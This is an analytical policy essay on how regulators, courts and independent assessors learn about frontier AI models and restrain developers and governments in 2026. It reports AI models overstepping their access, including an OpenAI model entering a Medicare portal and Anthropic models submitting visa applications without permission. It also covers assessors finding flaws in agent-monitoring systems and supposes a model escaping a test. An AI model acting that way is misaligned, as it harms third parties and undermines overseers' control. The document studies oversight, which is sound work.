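Redacted summaries reveal much less to attackers, but they can be accurate and still mislead. The US government told Congress in a public report that it had made 212 applications for business records in 2012. Readers could not tell from that figure that one order could cover every call made by millions of people. A useful summary of government AI use would therefore have to include how many people a system affects as well as the number of contracts or models.

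Who does the redacting also matters. OpenAI redacted some findings that METR wanted to share from a later pilot assessment of its safety systems, according to Hindustan Times. California and New York make companies keep the full versions of their safety documents. A regulator that compared these with the public versions could catch a company citing security to hide something embarrassing. When the redactions protect the government, a court or a cross-party committee would have to make the comparison, because a regulator in the executive branch would share the government's interest in hiding the facts.

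Delaying publication can protect a secret while it is valuable and still let the public learn it later. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first how an internal model is related to public ones, and publishing that information after a delay. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, written for a possible US-China agreement in which neither side has to trust the other, addresses how soon people should learn about experiments and training runs as well as who should see them. A suitable delay depends on how quickly the information could still change a decision. With a six-month delay, the public would have learned nothing about GPT-4 until OpenAI was already selling it, while a one-month delay would have left people five months to object.

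Fixed reporting schedules can also be too slow. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using the model, so a report due every 90 days might not have come until after publication. Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner, so Anthropic would have had to report when its staff began using the model. The company would still have to judge which changes are significant, and Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent changes could tempt developers to rush their reports.

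Developers could reasonably publish their rules in full, along with prompt summaries of new capabilities and serious incidents, while regulators and legislators from more than one party receive the details. Developers could publish technical secrets later, on a date fixed in advance. A company or government that wanted to delay publication would then have to persuade someone outside its control that it was still dangerous to publish.

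## Do regulators learn enough, and soon enough, to restrain a developer?

Rules about redaction and publication dates rely on someone outside the company knowing there is something to publish. Someone usually does with an ordinary product, because customers complain, rivals test it and journalists review it. A model used only inside the company produces no such signals, so officials depend on what the company tells them until something goes wrong in public.

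### What the rules on internal use miss

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, compares how four sets of rules treat such models. They checked whether each set covers internal use, whether its assessments stay current as a model changes, and whether officials can find out for themselves what a company is running. They found gaps in all four. The last row of the table covers a federal bill from September 2025 that Congress has not passed.

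| Rules | Does internal use count? | What prompts a new assessment | What officials can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, because a company can put a system into service for its "own use" | A material change in capability, as the company judges it | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
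| California, SB 53 | Yes, but the law does not define "extensive" use | A quarterly schedule, plus changes the company considers substantial | Summaries of risk assessments; incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term, for models with a link to New York | The same as in California | The same as in California, plus a register of large developers |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | In principle, but its ban applies only to models released outside the company | A planned release | Code, training data and model weights, if officials know whom to ask |

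The federal bill has the widest gap. It would require every developer of advanced AI to give the Energy Department its code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on noncompliant models applies only when a developer releases one from its custody. A company could ignore the department's requests and run a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban.

California and New York law expressly covers internal use. Both states require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither specifies how many users or weeks of use count as extensive. A model may pass gradually from an experiment by a few researchers to something the whole company relies on, and the company decides when its use became extensive.

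Quarterly reports can also miss large improvements that build up through small changes. A developer can retrain an internal model on its own code every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions without announcing a release. If each day's changes made a model 1 per cent better at some task, it would be about 80 per cent better after 60 working days (1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82), though no single change would have seemed worth reporting.

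Officials may also need to know how much computing a company used and what it built to show that a law covers it, but they can demand that information only from companies the law covers. New York's register partly solves this problem. It probably matters less today than Kwon and Casper suggest, because by Khan's count the United States has only about five frontier developers, and their identities are well known. Officials are hampered more by not knowing which models those five are running, and a register of companies does not help with that. The reports they do receive are summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state law gives officials a technical way to check them.

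Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to the way governments regulate ordinary products, which a company develops before selling and which create risk when customers use them. A company can use an AI model internally for valuable work while still developing it. A broad definition of internal deployment would burden ordinary experiments, while a narrow one would leave out some of the most important uses. Other industries have found ways around this problem. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they start testing.

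Illinois will require annual audits, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself. Both measures should help officials check what a company tells them, but they are less useful for identifying when an internal model has changed enough to be worth examining.

### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, examines California's SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is supposed to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence and giving officials a way to check it.

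Singer and his co-authors call the law a "critical first step", but it mainly produces information and leaves California with much still to do. The state needs more capable evaluators, and it must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents and work out how to respond if AI fully automates AI research. Officials are also still making basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to deal with first.

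Expertise is scarce enough that California and the AI companies have both hired people who worked on the report. One member of its writing group has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the project, now works at OpenAI. The public cannot yet judge how much the companies have reported, because the office does not have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027.

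California's most forceful action against a developer seems to rest on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he described as one of at least 80 incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.

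California had financial reasons to be lenient. Its AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The lawsuit also suggests that officials may learn little even when they ask. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. According to The Vanguard USA's account of the complaint, the company produced little except public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has investigated openly, published a technical report and an independent one, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested either account, and a plaintiff has an interest in making the defendant look secretive. But if Bonta is roughly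 right, a state with its own AI transparency law and a subpoena could not get detailed answers about incidents the company had already acknowledged.

### How late the news arrived in 2026

An OpenAI model gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies that year often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

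In late September, Anthropic discovered several cases in which its models had used outside organisations' systems, including government websites, without permission. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The next day it published a report and informed the White House. It said it had notified every agency involved, but the report didn't name them, partly because some affected organisations had asked not to be named. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, notes that the Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release that morning.

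The White House responded the same day through its new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation that was not voluntary. Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

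The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as Aydogan points out. Companies therefore had to guess at F, the fine in the deterrence condition. They might still take the demand seriously, because the same administration had shut down two of Anthropic's models in one evening in June. But a company that thinks an incident is minor, or expects nobody else to find it, has much less reason to report it than if a law set a definite penalty for failing to report.

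### Comparing the delays with the pace of progress

One way to judge these delays is by how far AI advances while officials wait. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, gives models tasks, mostly in software, to estimate their "time horizon". A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Several recent estimates have the best models' time horizon doubling about every four months, or 122 days. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(d/122) during a delay of d days.

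| Delay | Days | Share of a doubling | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's and Illinois's deadline for most incidents | 3 | 0.02 | 2 per cent |
| California's deadline for most incidents | 15 | 0.12 | 9 per cent |
| From the Medicare access to OpenAI's report | 84 | 0.69 | 61 per cent |
| A quarterly summary | 91 | 0.75 | 68 per cent |
| From OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack to California's lawsuit | 118 | 0.97 | 96 per cent |

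These figures are rough. METR's January 2026 estimate implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while the average since 2019 was closer to seven months. The 84-day Medicare delay could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.94 of a doubling. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had reached by the spring of 2026. A longer time horizon does not make a model proportionately more dangerous. Capability also rises in jumps, when developers finish new models, so a delay of this length might cover two new models or none.

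The comparison still helps show which delays matter. Fifteen days is short by this standard, but a quarterly summary may describe a model that the company has already replaced with a much better one. For some incidents, the pace of progress doesn't matter, because a criminal can use stolen data or an unpatched flaw within hours.

Shorter legal deadlines would have a limited effect because they start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the Medicare access, depending on when in August it found out, and between 10 and 40 more days to tell the government. A 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by at most 25 days, and New York's 72-hour deadline by at most 37. Discovering the access on the day it happened would have saved at least 44 days. It isn't clear that the incident would have met California's narrow definition of a critical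 safety incident. Anthropic took more than three months to find the visa application from May, then told the State Department within about two weeks. Legislators who want earlier warnings should therefore pay at least as much attention to how well companies monitor their own models as to reporting deadlines.

### Assessors inside the company

A company's monitoring of its own models is difficult to judge from outside. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, as its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes. These tests can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone inside the company would notice if it misbehaved.

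An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the research group GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their staff had six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. They had so much material to read that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

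Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle:

- which systems and practices the assessors may examine
- how they gather information
- how long they stay
- when they come, and whether they can come unannounced
- what terms protect their independence and the company's secrets
- what they may publish
- whom they tell if they find something serious

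They recommend that assessors examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and should work there continuously because the systems change so quickly. If the company refuses a request for information, it should give a specific reason. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. The company would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it intended to adopt.

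Outside assessors stationed permanently at a company take up employees' time, and they may accidentally see trade secrets or find something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the assessors, limiting what they can take off the premises and making them wait before working for a competitor. Banks and meat producers already accept inspectors on similar terms.

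### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the day California sued, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

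Apollo has published its terms in some detail. The table compares them with GovAI's recommendations.

| Question | Recommended | Agreed with Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment, with further information on request | Four claims about whether models undermine their developer's intentions, for specified models and periods |
| Whom can they talk to? | The same people as an employee doing similar work | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
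| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months, with a team of six |
| What can the company withhold? | Only information it has a specific reason to refuse | Information that is technically infeasible to share, or sensitive for security or intellectual property |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports |
| Who controls redactions? | The company has a narrow right to redact, and assessors say whether the redactions matter | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

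Apollo has access to code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which goes well beyond ordinary outside testing, but its access to people is much weaker. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who worries that a safety test was a sham may not be on the approved list, and might not want the company to know about the conversation.

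OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily. But he notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the company linked the programme to its White House commitments without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The published terms do fall short of that promise, as he says. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access closer to an employee's, though with an exception for its models' architectures.

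Payment is a separate threat to independence. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It therefore has no fee to lose if it publishes bad news, but it could lose its access. Goodfire's role is less independent, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence to some degree.

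The right to publish may matter even more, because the public and most officials will see only what the assessors release. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes for them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful protection because repeated refusals would be embarrassing.

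METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public did not get a broad summary until 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

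These arrangements give governments only indirect visibility. Charnock and colleagues propose sending the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but only as a later step. Otherwise, a regulator who wants to know what an assessor found will often have to read the public report or ask the company.

### The White House Accord

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" makes outside assessment part of federal policy but not a legal duty. President Trump announced the one-page document, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee all three. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super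 intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign, although he has expressed general support for embedded assessments.

On 3 December the companies met the administration's task force and accepted deadlines for their accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes it as a "nonbinding accord". By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

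The deadlines make the promises easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be news. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. The controls are meant to cover "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of Semafor's reporting. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group. Each company will also hire its own auditor, so it could help write the standard and then choose the firm that judges whether it has met it.

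### Whether visibility has changed what developers do

There is little evidence that legal reporting duties have changed a developer's conduct, partly because successful deterrence is hard to see. A company that runs a safety test because it fears a fine under SB 53 has no reason to announce its motive, and its quarterly summaries to California are confidential. The strongest government actions of 2026 also did not rely on reporting duties. The June directive stopped Anthropic's models by order, and California's lawsuit followed an attack that was already public. A court may yet force OpenAI to change, but the case had only just begun by December.

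Public pressure has a clearer record. OpenAI promised deeper access for evaluators within weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and published its disclosure framework four days after that promise. Neither California nor the White House had ordered it to do so. Public pressure seems to have been better at getting OpenAI to make promises than to keep them in full, because the November agreements gave assessors much less access than employees have. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the Accord, so the White House probably deserves some credit for them.

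Companies made the best-documented changes to how they run their models by their own choice, after someone found a specific fault. After discovering the incidents it disclosed in October, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during training. It had done this by the time the White House called reporting mandatory. OpenAI patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. In both cases, people with access to the company's systems found the problem, and the company had its own reasons to fix it.

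Visibility can therefore change a developer's conduct, at least when the remedy is easy and the company wants to avoid further embarrassment. Supporters of government visibility need it to work in a harder case, where an official reads a confidential report and makes a company stop using a model that is earning it money or speeding up its research. Neither California nor any company has said publicly that this happened under SB 53 in 2026.

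## Can an oversight body restrain the government it belongs to?

An official who wants a company to stop using a profitable model can at least call on the rest of the government for help, whereas stopping a defence ministry from using one requires the government to restrain itself. This can fail for three separate reasons: the law may exempt the state from the rules, the overseer may report to the people it would have to restrain, or the government may gather information about a model to make it safe and then use that information to acquire the model.

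These problems need different remedies. Making an inspector independent achieves nothing if the law does not let her enter the building. If she has the right to enter but her superior runs the building, she may choose not to inspect it.

### Laws that exempt the state

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption depends only on purpose, it also covers a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army. EU legislators had limited power to regulate these uses, because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

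The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption a good deal. If an army lends its surveillance system to the police, the police have to comply with the Act. A supplier that sells one system to both soldiers and hospitals must also comply, although the Act does not cover the soldiers' use of it. The exemption also applies only to finished AI systems, not to the general-purpose models they are built on. A developer that sells a highly capable model across Europe therefore keeps its duties under the Act even if some of its customers are defence ministries. The EU's AI Office can learn a fair amount about such a model, but almost nothing about how a ministry uses it.

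The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is aimed first at public authorities and gives each country some choice over how to deal with private companies. It requires countries to have independent and impartial bodies that oversee compliance. But a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all.

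Activities covered by the national security exemption must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. An AI system that helped a president ignore parliament would clearly violate this condition. But in practice, the government claiming the exemption is the first to judge whether it has met the condition, and the convention does not require it to let the independent bodies check.

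Governments have legitimate reasons for such exemptions. Publishing the weaknesses of a missile defence system would help an enemy, and armed forces must already obey the laws of war and answer to military courts and parliamentary committees. The exemptions leave these checks in place but exclude the officials who know most about AI.

An American state that tried to regulate the Pentagon's AI would face a constitutional barrier. The Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states may not control the federal government's operations unless Congress lets them. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court ruled that federal installations in Kentucky, including Army bases, did not need state air pollution permits. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year to require them. It could also open federal AI to state inspectors, but that seems unlikely because Congress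 has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

States have more freedom to regulate federal contractors, provided they treat contractors like everyone else. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington state law that made it easier for contractors' employees at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because the law singled out people working for the federal government. California can therefore probably enforce SB 53 against a developer that sells to the Pentagon, but a California law that covered only the Pentagon's versions of models would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. A duty to disclose every version that departs from a developer's published rules, whoever the customer is, would be more likely to survive one, though the federal government could still classify the details.

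### CAISI and the White House

Federal officials do not face this constitutional obstacle, but their main AI testing body, CAISI, works for the president. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it after President Trump returned to office.

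The centre tests companies' models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed during Biden's presidency to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI made agreements in May 2026, after which the centre could test models from most of the leading US developers.

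CAISI was losing its leaders at the same time. In April its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The White House also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to a June article in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, gave the instruction, which was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. White House officials also had the centre take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models internally. The order gave agencies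 until 1 August to finish the relevant work, but the centre had not resumed publishing when ABC News ran an Associated Press report on its troubles on 8 November.

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays the report, says they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The November account that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office fits this plan.

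The directors' departures, the missing reports and the questions from Congress are well established, but who gave the orders and why is less certain. Journalists did not name their sources for the June halt, the White House's part in removing the April director, the October plan or the informal reporting. The October report is harder to dismiss because one of its sources was a White House official who defended the move and blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

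The critics worry that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though they cited no finding that anyone had changed. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work.

The hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money is understandable, since it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Closeness would also make its warnings more likely to reach someone who could act on them.

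This argument is reasonable for companies, because the centre needs powerful people to listen if it finds a dangerous flaw in a developer's model. But if it found that the White House was misusing a model, the same reporting line would take that finding to the White House. More independence alone would not solve this, because CAISI's agreements give it access to developers' models but not to the government's use of them.

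### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that accompanied the halt gave security agencies the leading role in examining frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes three departments responsible: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

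These departments had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

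An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The draft also left the Commerce Department out of the consultations. At the doubling rate used earlier to judge reporting delays, the length of tasks AI can handle grows by about 19 per cent in 30 days and 67 per cent in 90. These averages may understate the value of early access, because a new model can be much better than the last one, and only its developer and the government would have it for a month.

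Developers do not have to take part. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies to only one section of the order, and a later clause preserves every legal power agencies already had. The government used one of those powers, export control, to shut down two Anthropic models ten days after the president signed it.

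Lawyers have therefore been wary of the word "voluntary". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes the extent of the system it sets up. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* adds that developers may not know the secret threshold until the NSA applies it to them, and that a president can easily revise an executive order. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that a major developer could decline to participate, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or that 30 days could be too short to find the dangers.

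The NSA is a sensible choice for testing whether a model can hack because it has extensive hacking expertise. But it also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so the benchmark measures an ability it would like to have. The order mentions confidentiality rules and limits on how agencies may use the models they receive. Those limits could forbid the NSA from using a model in its own operations, but the order does not specify them.

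### From testing models to acquiring them

Three days after the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It also gave them 120 days to update their purchasing procedures and close the gap between what the public can use and what they can. The Defense Department and the NSA have duties under both the order and the memorandum, so they help assess the models they are directed to obtain. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

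The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this, since a supplier that could switch off its systems during a battle would be a serious weakness. But this requirement removes one of the few ways to stop a government that is misusing a model.

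Some of the memorandum's rules do restrain the government. It forbids security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses it of paying "lip service" to rights. That seems harsh as a description of the rules, which are fairly clear. EPIC has a stronger case on enforcement, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court and puts sensitive matters in a classified annex.

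### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, combines promotion and oversight at a higher level. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Of the four leaders, only Ferguson heads a body that Congress designed to be independent of the president.

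The Super Intelligence Force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. It is also supposed to protect Americans' interests. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and the announcement did not say what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Susie Wiles was chief of staff at the time, but Stephen Miller held the post by November, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

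The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules.

Michael will build the system through which developers warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). His main job is to keep the US military technologically ahead. If a developer reported that its model had escaped from a test and broken into a well-defended network, a safety official would see a model that needs better controls, but a Pentagon technology chief might also see a capability worth having. Nothing suggests that Michael has treated a report this way, but he has a conflict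 of interest because he would both receive the warning and benefit from the capability.

Clayton has similar conflicts. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead broad domestic discussions of technology and economic policy while running the intelligence agencies. After Cairncross left in November, Clayton also became acting national cyber director and will serve until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Under the June order, the NSA's director has to consult the national cyber director before designating a model. Clayton oversees the NSA as part of the intelligence community, so for now its director has to consult the same official who oversees the agency. If the October plan for CAISI went ahead and Cairncross's part in it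 passed to his successor, Clayton would also supervise the centre's senior staff.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will protect US AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud. That list does not include US officials who might misuse AI.

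There is a case for giving a few people control of several agencies. The government has few AI experts, and a small group can respond to an incident within hours, as the Force did when Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions in October. Officials who buy AI also want it to work safely, so they have a motive to find a model's accidental faults. That gives them little reason to object if a president misuses a model that works as intended.

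### The power to take a model and the evidence

If a developer refused to cooperate, the government could place a priority order under the Defense Production Act, and anyone who wilfully refused the order could face a fine or prison. Section 705 of the Act lets the president gather information to help administer the rest of the Act, so officials could use it to find out which developer has the model they want, then place a priority order for that model. The section protects confidential business information from disclosure, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This helps keep the information from competitors but does little to protect a developer from the government.

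Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual prices and terms. So officials could probably get an existing model or computing time ahead of other customers more easily than they could make a developer train a version that obeys the president, though lawyers could argue at length over whether a retrained model counts as a new product.

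None of this shows that the government has taken a model, and no public evidence connects CAISI's tests or the June order to a seizure. Good evidence would be a priority order that names a model, a contract a developer signed under threat, or records of an agency using a model for operations after receiving it for testing. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Act in their dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, but that dispute was over the terms of a contract. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the benchmark is classified and any access agreements would probably be confidential too. The government's powers and incentives are public, so it is fair to design safeguards against misuse before anyone can prove it has happened.

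### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has given one body the job of both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology before. In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made nuclear weapons, to encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety. On paper, the Commission had much of the independence that CAISI lacks. Its five members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law also required the Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed.

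Reporting to Congress did not resolve the conflict between the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, partly because the joint committee overseeing it was itself enthusiastic about nuclear power. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to be confident that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe at that site. The Commission let construction begin anyway and kept the advice from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory group permanent by law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

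Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian nuclear safety. Weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power went to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

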